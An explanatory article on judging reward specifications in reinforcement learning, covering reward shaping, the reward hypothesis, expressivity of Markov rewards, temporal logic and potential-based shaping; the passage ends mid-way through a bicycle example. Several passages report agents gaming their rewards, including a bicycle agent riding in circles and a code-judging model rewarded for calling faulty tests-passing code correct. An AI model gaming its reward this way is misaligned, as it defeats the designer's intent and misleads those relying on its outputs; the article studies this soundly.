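# Criteria for judging reward specifications in reinforcement learning

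## Reward functions and the other ways of giving an agent a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The designer supplies a task specification instead of showing the agent the right actions. The specification is usually a reward function, which gives a number for each step the agent takes. A learning algorithm then changes the agent's behaviour to make the sum of these numbers as large as possible. Engineers have trained Go programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots in this way. A designer can write many different specifications for almost any task, and these can produce very different agents.

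### Learning from reward on a small grid

The Hungry-Thirsty domain, a grid with food in one corner and water in another, is a simple example of a reinforcement learning task. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced it in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) adapted it in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* to study how people write rewards. In the adapted version, an episode lasts 200 steps on a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid, where walls block some moves. On each step the agent moves in one of four directions, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it removes hunger for a single step. Thirst returns at random, with probability 0.1 per step, and only drinking at the water ends it. The agent's job is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, so it has to walk to the water whenever it gets thirsty and then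 return to the food.

The state is the agent's situation at one moment, which here means its location, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. A transition is the change from one state to the next, which depends on the agent's action and partly on chance. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor (explained below) make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a task. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

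Booth and colleagues let the reward depend only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers [a, b, c, d] describe it completely. The table gives two examples, one sparse and one dense. The sparse reward counts the steps without hunger. The dense reward was the best of the 3,240 that Singh and colleagues tried on the original version of the grid, where the agent lives for 75,000 steps without a restart.

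| Agent's condition | Symbol | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | a | 0 | −0.05 |
| hungry, not thirsty | b | 0 | −0.01 |
| not hungry, thirsty | c | 1 | 1.0 |
| not hungry, not thirsty | d | 1 | 0.5 |

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent starts one cell away from the food, hungry but not thirsty. It steps onto the food, eats, eats again, and by chance becomes thirsty during the second meal. It passes through four states: hungry, hungry, not hungry, and not hungry but thirsty. With γ = 0.9, the sparse reward gives a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539. The dense reward gives −0.01 − 0.009 + 0.405 + 0.729 = 1.115 for the same behaviour.

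The discount factor is part of the specification, just as the four numbers are. In the worst layout of the larger grid, food and water are 16 steps apart. A reward of 1 that is 16 steps away is worth about 0.85 with γ = 0.99 but only about 0.000015 with γ = 0.5, so an agent with γ = 0.5 has almost no reason to make the trip.

Singh and colleagues trained their agents with Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, which estimates the return it will collect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. After every step, it moves the entry for the action it just took a little towards r + γ·max Q(s′, ·), which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally tries a random one to explore. The first successful meal raises the entry for eating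 at the food. On a later visit, the entry for stepping onto the food rises too, because that step now leads to a state with a higher estimated value. Higher estimates spread backwards in this way, cell by cell, towards the water.

Because chance plays a part, one policy can produce many trajectories, so the algorithm maximises the average, or expected, return. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give a driving example in which a safe trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This reward therefore ranks the dangerous driver above the parked car, even if its designer would prefer the parked car. Every reward function, together with its discount factor, ranks all possible behaviours in this way, including those its designer never considered.

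### What the designer wants, the task metric and the reward

The designer's intention, the success metric and the reward are different things, though they are easily confused. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that search for rewards automatically, illustrates the difference with a robot that handles a cube. The designer wants the robot to pick up the cube and hold it at a certain height for two seconds. The metric is the share of test episodes with a successful hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. The reward might be a sum of three terms, for reaching the cube, lifting it and keeping it up. A robot that repeatedly lifted and dropped the cube would collect a lot of this reward but score 0 on the metric.

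On the grid, the true task metric is the number of steps without hunger. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found also penalises thirst, which the metric ignores, yet agents trained on it scored higher on the metric than agents trained on any reward that depended on hunger alone. Singh and colleagues concluded that one should choose a reward for the agent it produces. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on rewards written by a language model, states this as an optimisation problem: find the reward R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm arrives at under R and F is its score on the metric. A policy can also earn a high return under R but score poorly on F. Booth and colleagues note that if a reward gives more for being hungry and not thirsty than for either condition without hunger, the best policy is to go to the water and keep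 drinking, which earns a high return while the metric stays near zero.

The metric can also miss the intention. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises. For driving, it lists progress, collisions, fuel, passenger experience, effects on pedestrians and more, and there is no agreed formula for weighing these in a single number. The same problem occurs with simulated robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes two hand-scripted policies for HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. The scripts hop facing backwards or rock in place, yet they earn about as much of the benchmark's own reward for walking and crawling as the best learned policies. The study's human ratings come from only two of its authors, but anyone can see without ratings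 that rocking in place is not walking.

The regret of a policy π is J(π*) − J(π), where J(π) is the policy's average score on the true task metric and π* is the best policy available. If the best policy on some layout of the grid averages 80 steps without hunger and a trained agent averages 60, the agent's regret is 20 steps. An agent that stays at the water and never eats has a regret of 80 steps, however large its return. In a big environment the best policy is usually unknown, and using the best recorded score instead may understate the regret.

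### The forms a specification can take

A sparse reward is zero on nearly every step. Typically it is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. It is often the same as the metric, as in the robot-hand tasks that Ma and colleagues used. But an untrained agent may act for a very long time before it receives any reward, and until then it has nothing to learn from.

A dense reward gives feedback on most steps. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual one for a simulated walker, which combines terms for survival and forward movement with a penalty for control effort. Many dense rewards contain reward shaping, which is reward that guides learning but does not measure success. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on driving and found that 13 used shaping, such as a bonus for keeping to the centre of the lane. Shaping can change which policy is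 best, although potential-based shaping provably does not.

The designer can also name a goal state. The simplest reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 elsewhere. A denser reward is minus the distance to the goal, but its effect depends on how distance is measured. On the grid, using straight-line distance to the food would lead the agent up against a wall that it should walk around, whereas using the number of steps still needed would not.

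A temporal logic formula states a condition on a whole trajectory. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark for agents that follow such instructions, uses linear temporal logic, which combines yes-or-no facts about the state with operators for "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". One formula in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) requires fact b to become true eventually and fact a to stay false until then. On the grid, this could express "do not eat before you have drunk". A trajectory either satisfies the formula or does not, and training aims to maximize the probability that it does.

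A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks events and changes the reward as the task progresses. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must bring coffee to an office. In the machine's first state, nothing earns a reward. Picking up the coffee moves the machine to its second state, where reaching the office earns one. A reward based only on the robot's location could not distinguish arriving with the coffee from arriving without it. As *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains, standard algorithms still apply if the agent observes the machine's state along with its surroundings.

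People who cannot write a rule can often tell which of two attempts they prefer. A reward model learned from preferences is typically a neural network fitted to many such comparisons. The fitting usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B at exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))), where R is the total reward the network gives an attempt. If A's total reward is 1 higher than B's, the probability that the person prefers A is 73%.

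For some tasks, a program can check the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal proofs and games among them, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls training against automatic checks the dominant way to train language models after their initial training on text. A check may not cover everything the designer wants. Every correct program passes its unit tests, but a program that passes them can still be wrong, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a model that has to judge whether code is correct. Its reward depends only on tests, so the model is rewarded for answering "correct" about any faulty program that passes them.

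Finally, a language model can write the reward function as code. In Eureka, GPT-4 receives the environment's source code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward programs. Eureka trains a policy on each program that runs without errors and reports to GPT-4 how each term of the best reward changed during training. GPT-4 then writes the next batch. One reward printed in the paper, for a robot hand that turns an object, is 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × a penalty for spinning too fast. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

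These forms overlap because their names describe different properties of a reward. "Sparse" and "dense" describe how often it gives feedback, "reward machine" describes the format it is written in, and "learned from preferences" describes where it came from. A reward machine can be sparse, for example, and rewards written by a language model are usually dense.

### Four questions about a specification

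A specification can be judged on four criteria. The first is its match with intent, which is whether it ranks behaviour as the designer would. The second is speed, or how much experience an agent needs before it behaves well. The third is robustness, meaning whether the reward still works when part of the learning context changes (the algorithm, its settings or the environment). The fourth is how much the designer must know to write the specification.

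In the grid example, different criteria favor different rewards. The sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] matches the intention exactly and requires the designer to know only that hunger counts. However, many algorithms learn faster from a reward that also treats thirst as bad, and the designer must know that thirst prevents eating to write one. The size of the penalty matters too. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the best gap between b and a was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it beat the rewards that ignored thirst.

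The obvious way to settle these questions is to train an agent on the reward and watch how it behaves. Knox and colleagues report, from anecdote, that this is common practice, but they found no documented procedure for it. It also takes a lot of computation. Eureka's search trains up to 400 policies for each environment. Even on the Hungry Thirsty grid, Booth and colleagues needed 3 to 11 minutes to train each neural-network agent, and they cut their set of 5,196 rewards to 107 for those experiments.

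The result of training an agent to test a reward is also hard to interpret, because the agent's behaviour depends on both the reward and the algorithm, as Yu and colleagues also warn. An agent that starves may have a bad reward, or a good reward and an unsuitable learning rate. An agent that behaves well may have trained too briefly to discover that worse behaviour earns more reward. Muslimani and colleagues add that a designer who keeps adjusting the reward until the agent looks right may produce a reward that suits only one algorithm or environment. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a four-legged robot trained with a reward that Eureka had found purely in simulation, with no variation of the simulated conditions, had a forward speed of 0.0 metres per second in reality.

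People watching an agent can also miss what matters. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks, but only at 0.36 on tasks involving physical care of a patient. One policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, a force that is enough to cause severe pain but hard to see in a video.

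An observer also can't tell from a video how hard the reward was to design. A well-fed agent looks the same whether its reward took a minute to write or a week of failed attempts. Designing a reward can be hard even for experts. When Booth and colleagues asked 30 of them for a reward that would work on every layout of this grid, 53% submitted one that did not.

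## Whether a reward can express the task at all

For some tasks, no choice of reward values ranks behaviour as the designer would. When an agent trained on such a task misbehaves, the designer has to change the form of the specification instead of looking for a better reward.

### The reward hypothesis and its premises

Much of the field assumes that a suitable reward always exists. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. This wording is too loose to prove or refute. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) made the hypothesis precise by working out what a designer's preferences must be like for it to hold.

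"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Because most environments involve chance, the preferences also cover lotteries, which yield different histories with different probabilities. The hypothesis rests on five axioms about these preferences.

| Axiom | Condition on the designer's preferences |
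|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | A is at least as good as B exactly when a coin that yields A or C is at least as good as the same coin yielding B or C |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B |
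| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility function u such that the better lottery always has the higher expected utility. The fifth allows this utility to be split into steps: u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t·h is step t followed by history h. This has the same form as the return, and r is a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. The converse also holds, so the hypothesis is true of exactly those goals that satisfy all five axioms. However, the discount may have to vary from step to step, and a fixed discount covers fewer goals.

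A reasonable designer could reject any of these axioms except perhaps transitivity. Completeness fails if the designer has no view on how many minutes of delay are as bad as a scratched door.

Independence fails when the task includes a limit on an average. Suppose a robot taxi should carry as many passengers as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per shift on average. Plan A carries 5 passengers and uses 10 units. Plan B carries 8 but uses 12, so the designer prefers A. Plan C carries 1 passenger and uses 4 units. If the taxi follows C on half of all shifts and A on the rest, it averages 3 passengers and 7 units. With B in place of A, it averages 4.5 passengers and 8 units. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the designer now prefers the one with B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained tasks can violate both independence and continuity.

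Continuity also rules out absolute priorities. If arriving on time is better than arriving late, and both are better than crashing, there must be some nonzero probability of a crash that the designer would accept to arrive on time rather than late. A designer who put safety strictly first would accept none, and so could never let the car drive, because every trip carries some probability of a crash. Many "absolute" priorities are probably just very large penalties, which a reward can express.

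The fifth axiom fails when the value of an action depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a coin toss gives an agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses to add 0 or 1. The designer scores each policy by its average total minus four times the variance of the total. Always adding 1 scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Adding 1 only after a 0 makes the total 1 every time and scores 1. The best choice therefore depends on the toss, which a Markov reward cannot take into account unless the state records it.

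The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well. This reply is weaker for reward models learned from preferences, because those models are trained on the inconsistent choices.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can pick out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to define the behaviour a designer wants in a particular environment. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, all of which must earn more than every other policy. It can also be an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked, or an ordering of trajectories, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a halfway point within twenty". For each definition, they prove that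 there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. Swapping the action names in one state turns the task into "take the same action in both", which is easier to picture. Suppose a robot passes through two corridors in turn and can keep left or right in each. The designer accepts either side as long as the robot doesn't switch. Let x_L and x_R be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and y_L and y_R those in the second.

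| First corridor, second corridor | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | x_L + γy_L | yes |
| right, right | x_R + γy_R | yes |
| left, right | x_L + γy_R | no |
| right, left | x_R + γy_L | no |

The two acceptable returns add up to x_L + x_R + γ(y_L + y_R), and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable returns were higher than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be larger. So no choice of the four numbers works, whatever the discount factor. This happens because y_L is the same whether the robot kept left or right before. Abel and colleagues give a larger version on a grid, where the agent may choose any direction but must always move in that direction.

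They also give a test for whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each state-action pair is weighted by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to use it. Requiring one policy to have a higher return than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The test requires all acceptable policies to have the same expected return, which must exceed that of every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single state by at least a margin m. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the rewards that make m as large as possible. If m is positive, those rewards express the task. Otherwise no reward does. In the corridors, the return of left-left must exceed that of left-right by at least m, and the return of right-right must exceed that of right-left by at least m. Adding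 the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2m, so m cannot be positive and the test correctly finds that no reward expresses the task.

Checking these neighbouring policies is enough because any bad policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and this series of changes must pass through a neighbour. The test runs in polynomial time, but it needs the exact transition probabilities and assumes that rewards can take any value. If the rewards must come from a finite set, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

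Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Some sets fail partly because the test requires all acceptable policies to earn exactly the same return. Suppose the robot only has to keep left at least once. A reward of 1 for each left then gives the three acceptable policies undiscounted returns of 2, 1 and 1, and gives right-right, the only bad policy, 0. This reward fails the strict version of the test but passes a lenient one in which acceptable policies may earn different amounts. For the same-side task, no reward passes either version.

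This should worry a designer very little if one good policy is enough. The designer of the corridor robot can choose the left and reward that. Any single deterministic policy can be made optimal by giving a reward of 1 only when the agent takes the action that policy would take, although a designer who can write that reward already knows what the agent should do. But training often stops short of the best policy, so the reward's ranking of the imperfect policies also matters because it guides the agent.

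### What memory, logic and several rewards add

Reward machines, like the coffee robot's, add memory. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) uses three functions to define how they work. A labelling function maps each step (s, a, s′) to the events that occur in it, such as "reached the storeroom". A transition function maps these events and the machine's current internal state to the next internal state. A third function assigns a reward function to each internal state.

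*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must go from s to t and then return to s. In a narrow aisle, the robot crosses the same cells both ways, and moving east is right on the way out but wrong on the way back, so the task requires keeping track of whether the robot has reached t. A reward machine can do this with three internal states (going out, coming back and finished) and give a reward of 1 for entering the last. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reward machines have the expressive power of regular languages, which covers sequences, loops and conditions.

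Linear temporal logic can express goals with no deadline. Suppose a robot has to reach a roof. A ladder gets it there at once half the time and otherwise breaks, leaving the robot stranded. The robot could instead walk to a lift, which then comes with probability q on each step. The lift is the better choice under the formula "eventually roof", because it succeeds with probability 1 for any q above 0. Jothimurugan and colleagues use an environment with this structure to show that the ladder can still have the higher expected discounted reward. With a reward of 1 for every step on the roof, γ = 0.99 and q = 0.001, the expected return is 49.5 for the ladder and 8.9 for the lift. The ladder has the higher return whenever q is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 here. Raising γ lowers this threshold, but a designer who doesn't know q can't be sure that the chosen γ is high enough.

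A reward machine with a fixed discount factor has the same problem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves that its score for a policy changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly, whereas the score under "eventually" can jump. For example, a robot that never steps towards an open door will never get through it, but one that takes the step with probability one in a million each time will eventually get through.

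Logic also makes coarser distinctions than reward does. In an environment without chance, every deterministic policy scores 0 or 1, so no formula can rank arriving in five steps above arriving in ten, and both above never arriving. A simple discounted reward for arriving produces this ranking.

Using several rewards at once can solve the corridor problem without any memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some collection of Markov rewards, if a policy counts as acceptable when it scores at least a set minimum on every reward. For the corridors, let the first reward be +1 for keeping left in the first corridor and −1 for keeping left in the second, and the second reward be its negative. Without discounting, left-left and right-right score 0 on both rewards. Left-right scores −1 on the second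 reward and right-left scores −1 on the first, so requiring at least 0 on both excludes only these two policies. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a robot that tosses a coin in each corridor also averages 0 on both rewards, even though it switches sides half the time.

### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for specifying a task. They call one formalism at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for every pair of formalisms, in both directions. They considered only policies that choose actions from the current state alone.

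These formalisms cannot be placed in a single order from least to most expressive. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, but reward machines and temporal logic can each express rankings that the other cannot. Rewards averaged over an infinite run can express some rankings that reward machines cannot, but they ignore anything that happens only near the start. Applying a function to the expected return can express "reach the goal with probability at least one half, and more is no better", which no score averaged over individual trajectories can. Another formalism adds a reward term for how the policy spreads its probability over actions. Leaving out Markov rewards, this makes five formalisms, each of which can express a ranking that none of the other four can.

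The most expressive formalisms can express so much because the designer has to specify so much. One of them is a list that ranks every policy. The 4 × 4 Hungry-Thirsty grid has 64 states and 6 actions, so the designer would have to rank more than 10⁴⁹ deterministic policies. A strong form of the multi-objective approach needs one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 24,576 rewards on this grid.

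Subramani and colleagues argue that none of the most expressive formalisms is easy to optimise with current techniques. They prove the limits on expressive power, but they only suspect that these formalisms are intractable in general, and they say they did not assess the trade-off between expressive power and tractability. For temporal logic, however, there is a proof of intractability.

### Why some logical goals have no learning guarantee

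A standard guarantee in learning theory is that an algorithm is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. This means that after some number of samples, the algorithm has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a policy whose score is within ε of the best. The number of samples needed may depend on δ, ε and how many states and actions there are, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

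Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a linear temporal logic formula allows the guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trajectory satisfies it. For example, "true for the next two steps" is finitary, but formulas that use "eventually" or "always" generally are not.

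Their small example shows why. An agent stands in front of two buttons. Each press of the first opens a door with probability p, and each press of the second locks the door for good with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The goal is "eventually open", so the right policy is to keep pressing the first button, which succeeds with probability 1. Until a press has an effect, the agent can't tell the buttons apart and can only guess. To choose the right one with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) trial presses. For δ = 0.1, that means 16 presses if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of presses is enough for every environment.

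Discounting avoids the difficulty by shrinking the loss from pressing the wrong button when p is small. If opening the door earns 1 and γ = 0.99, the right button is worth about 0.09 when p is 0.001 but only 0.0001 when p is one in a million. An agent that picks the wrong button in the second case loses so little that its policy still counts as nearly optimal. Under "eventually open", the same mistake loses all the value. The PAC guarantee for discounted rewards therefore holds partly because discounting gives almost no weight to the distant future.

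Yang and colleagues also tested published algorithms for such goals on this example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. Their theorem covers the worst case, so an algorithm may still do well in a particular environment. A guarantee is also possible if the designer knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities. Alternatively, the designer can accept a weaker guarantee, in which the algorithm reports how far from optimal its policy might be, even if the reported gap is sometimes the largest possible.

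The simplest remedy is a deadline. Episodes on the Hungry-Thirsty grid last 200 steps, so any formula about a single episode is finitary. Jothimurugan and colleagues show that, for such formulas, a reward of 1 at the deadline if the formula holds and 0 otherwise has the same best policies as the formula. But this reward is extremely sparse, since it comes only at the deadline. The deadline also changes the task, because a robot that reaches the roof on step 201 has failed. Designers who choose temporal logic because a formula can keep its meaning across environments must then pick a deadline that suits all those environments.

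### Adding memory to the state

In the corridor example, if the state in the second corridor includes which side the robot chose earlier, a reward of 1 for keeping to the same side solves the problem. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and others later repaired the original counterexample by adding to the state in this way. More generally, whenever preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the designer can define the reward for step t after history h as u(h·t) − u(h), the amount by which the step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the fifth axiom is no longer necessary.

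The objection holds for the corridors, but adding memory can make learning much harder. In the worst case the reward depends on the entire history, and 200 steps with 6 actions allow about 10¹⁵⁵ sequences of actions alone. An agent would almost never see the same history twice, so it could not learn from repetition. A reward machine keeps only the part of the history that matters, which is often small. The task of going to t and back needs three internal states. But the number of internal states multiplies the size of the learning problem. To visit ten cells of the 4 × 4 grid in any order, the agent must remember which ones it has visited, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 internal states and increases the Q-learning table from 384 entries to 393,216. The agent also has to detect events correctly, because a single missed visit can leave its memory wrong for the rest of the run.

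Some failures remain even with perfect memory. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that the gap between discounted rewards and goals such as "eventually roof" persists when the reward may depend on the full history. A complete record of the robot's steps need not show how slow the lift is. Memory doesn't help with the taxi's energy limit either, because the limit applies to an average over all possible shifts, and the record of one shift doesn't contain that average.

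## When two reward functions set the same task, and how to measure the difference

If one reward function expresses a task, so do infinitely many others. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no decision. A designer who wants to replace a trusted sparse reward with a dense one therefore learns little from comparing the two number by number. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward and a large multiple of it have very different values but rank all policies the same way. Flipping the sign of a tiny reward reverses the ranking of policies, even though the values barely change.

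### Three strengths of sameness

Two reward functions can agree on which policies are best, on how to rank all policies, or on how to rank all trajectories and lotteries over trajectories.

| The rewards agree on | What this means | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| best policies | The same policies have the highest expected return under both | Training finds a best policy and the environment stays as it is |
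| all policies | One policy beats another under one reward exactly when it does under the other | Training may stop early, but the environment stays as it is |
| all gambles | Both rewards put every trajectory and every lottery over trajectories in the same order | The probabilities in the environment may change |

If two reward functions rank gambles over trajectories the same way, they also rank policies the same way, because following a policy amounts to taking one particular gamble over trajectories. If they rank policies the same way, they also agree on which policies are best. Neither implication holds in reverse.

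Suppose an agent can follow one of three trajectories, A, B and C. The designer's reward gives them returns of 10, 5 and 0, and a substitute gives them 10, 0 and 5. A fully trained agent follows A under both. But if training stops before the agent discovers A, it will settle on B under the designer's reward and on C, which is worth nothing to the designer, under the substitute. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can also happen after complete training. If A becomes unreachable once the agent is deployed, an agent with the substitute reward will pursue C, the outcome its user likes least.

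Ranking trajectories correctly is still not enough when chance is involved, because the gaps between returns also matter. Returns of 10, 6 and 0 for trajectories A, B and C give the same order as returns of 10, 4 and 0. But an action that leads to A or C with equal probability has an expected return of 5, which is less than B's return in the first case and more than B's return in the second. Two sets of returns rank all gambles the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, which is the standard result for utilities.

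Two rewards can also rank all policies in an environment the same way but disagree about some gambles, because the environment offers only some gambles. Suppose pressing a button opens the left or right door with equal probability. One reward gives 1 whichever door opens, and another gives 2 for the left door and 0 for the right. Both make a press worth 1 on average, so they rank all policies alike. If the left door instead opens nine times in ten, a press is still worth 1 under the first reward but 1.8 under the second. An alternative action worth 1.2 is then better than pressing under the first reward and worse under the second. Changing the first reward into the second is an example of what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states S′ without changing the average under the original probabilities.

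Two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of multiplying by a positive number, S′-redistribution and potential-based shaping. If the rewards only have to share their best policies, more changes are allowed, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set for each task.

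### Why potential-based shaping leaves the task alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential-based shaping as a way to guide an agent without changing its task. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states nearer to success. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over three steps, the discounted extras add up to

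[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. The agent does not choose its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) cannot affect its decisions. The other term may affect them, because it depends on where and when the run ends.

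This term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If an episode can end in several states, their potentials can change the task. Suppose one end state gives a reward of 1 and has potential 0, while another gives a reward of 0 and has potential 5. Without discounting, and from a start with potential 0, the shaped return is 1 for the first and 5 for the second, so shaping reverses their order. Setting the potential of every end state to zero prevents this. The undiscounted version of the theorem assumes a single end state that the agent eventually reaches under any policy, so all runs gain the same final potential, whatever its value.

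Time limits are easy to overlook. On the Hungry-Thirsty grid, an episode stops after 200 steps wherever the agent is. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 10 at the food, an agent that ends the episode there keeps a bonus of 10 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 1.3. This equals the sparse reward for ten steps without hunger at that stage. To remove the bonus, the designer has to count the potential as zero after the last step.

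The original proof uses Q-values, the estimates that Q-learning keeps in its table. Klassen (2016) presents it in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The best attainable Q-values satisfy Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, ·)], where E is the average over next states. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

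Potential-based shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, which is a stronger property than the usual description that it preserves the best policy. With a single starting state and the right treatment of endings, it adds the same constant to every trajectory, so it also preserves the ranking of all gambles. It does change the course of learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that an agent without shaping makes the same updates if its initial Q-values are based on the potentials. A potential is in effect a first guess at how good each state is, and how much a good guess speeds up learning is a separate question.

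Conversely, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that any other change to the reward, apart from positive scaling, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. A bonus of some other form may still be harmless in a particular environment, as with the two doors, but the designer has to check.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, required an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. They had already taught an agent to balance using only a punishment for falling. According to Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), that took about 500 falls on average. For the ride to the goal, they at first rewarded the agent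 whenever it got closer and did not penalize it for moving away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward during the half of each lap that took it closer to the goal and received no penalty during the other half.

Klassen reduces the problem to four states in a row, numbered 1 to 4, with the goal just beyond 4. Every step forwards or backwards gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100. There is no discounting, so going straight from 1 to the goal gives a total of 97. A second reward function adds a bonus of 3 to each of the three forward steps before the goal.

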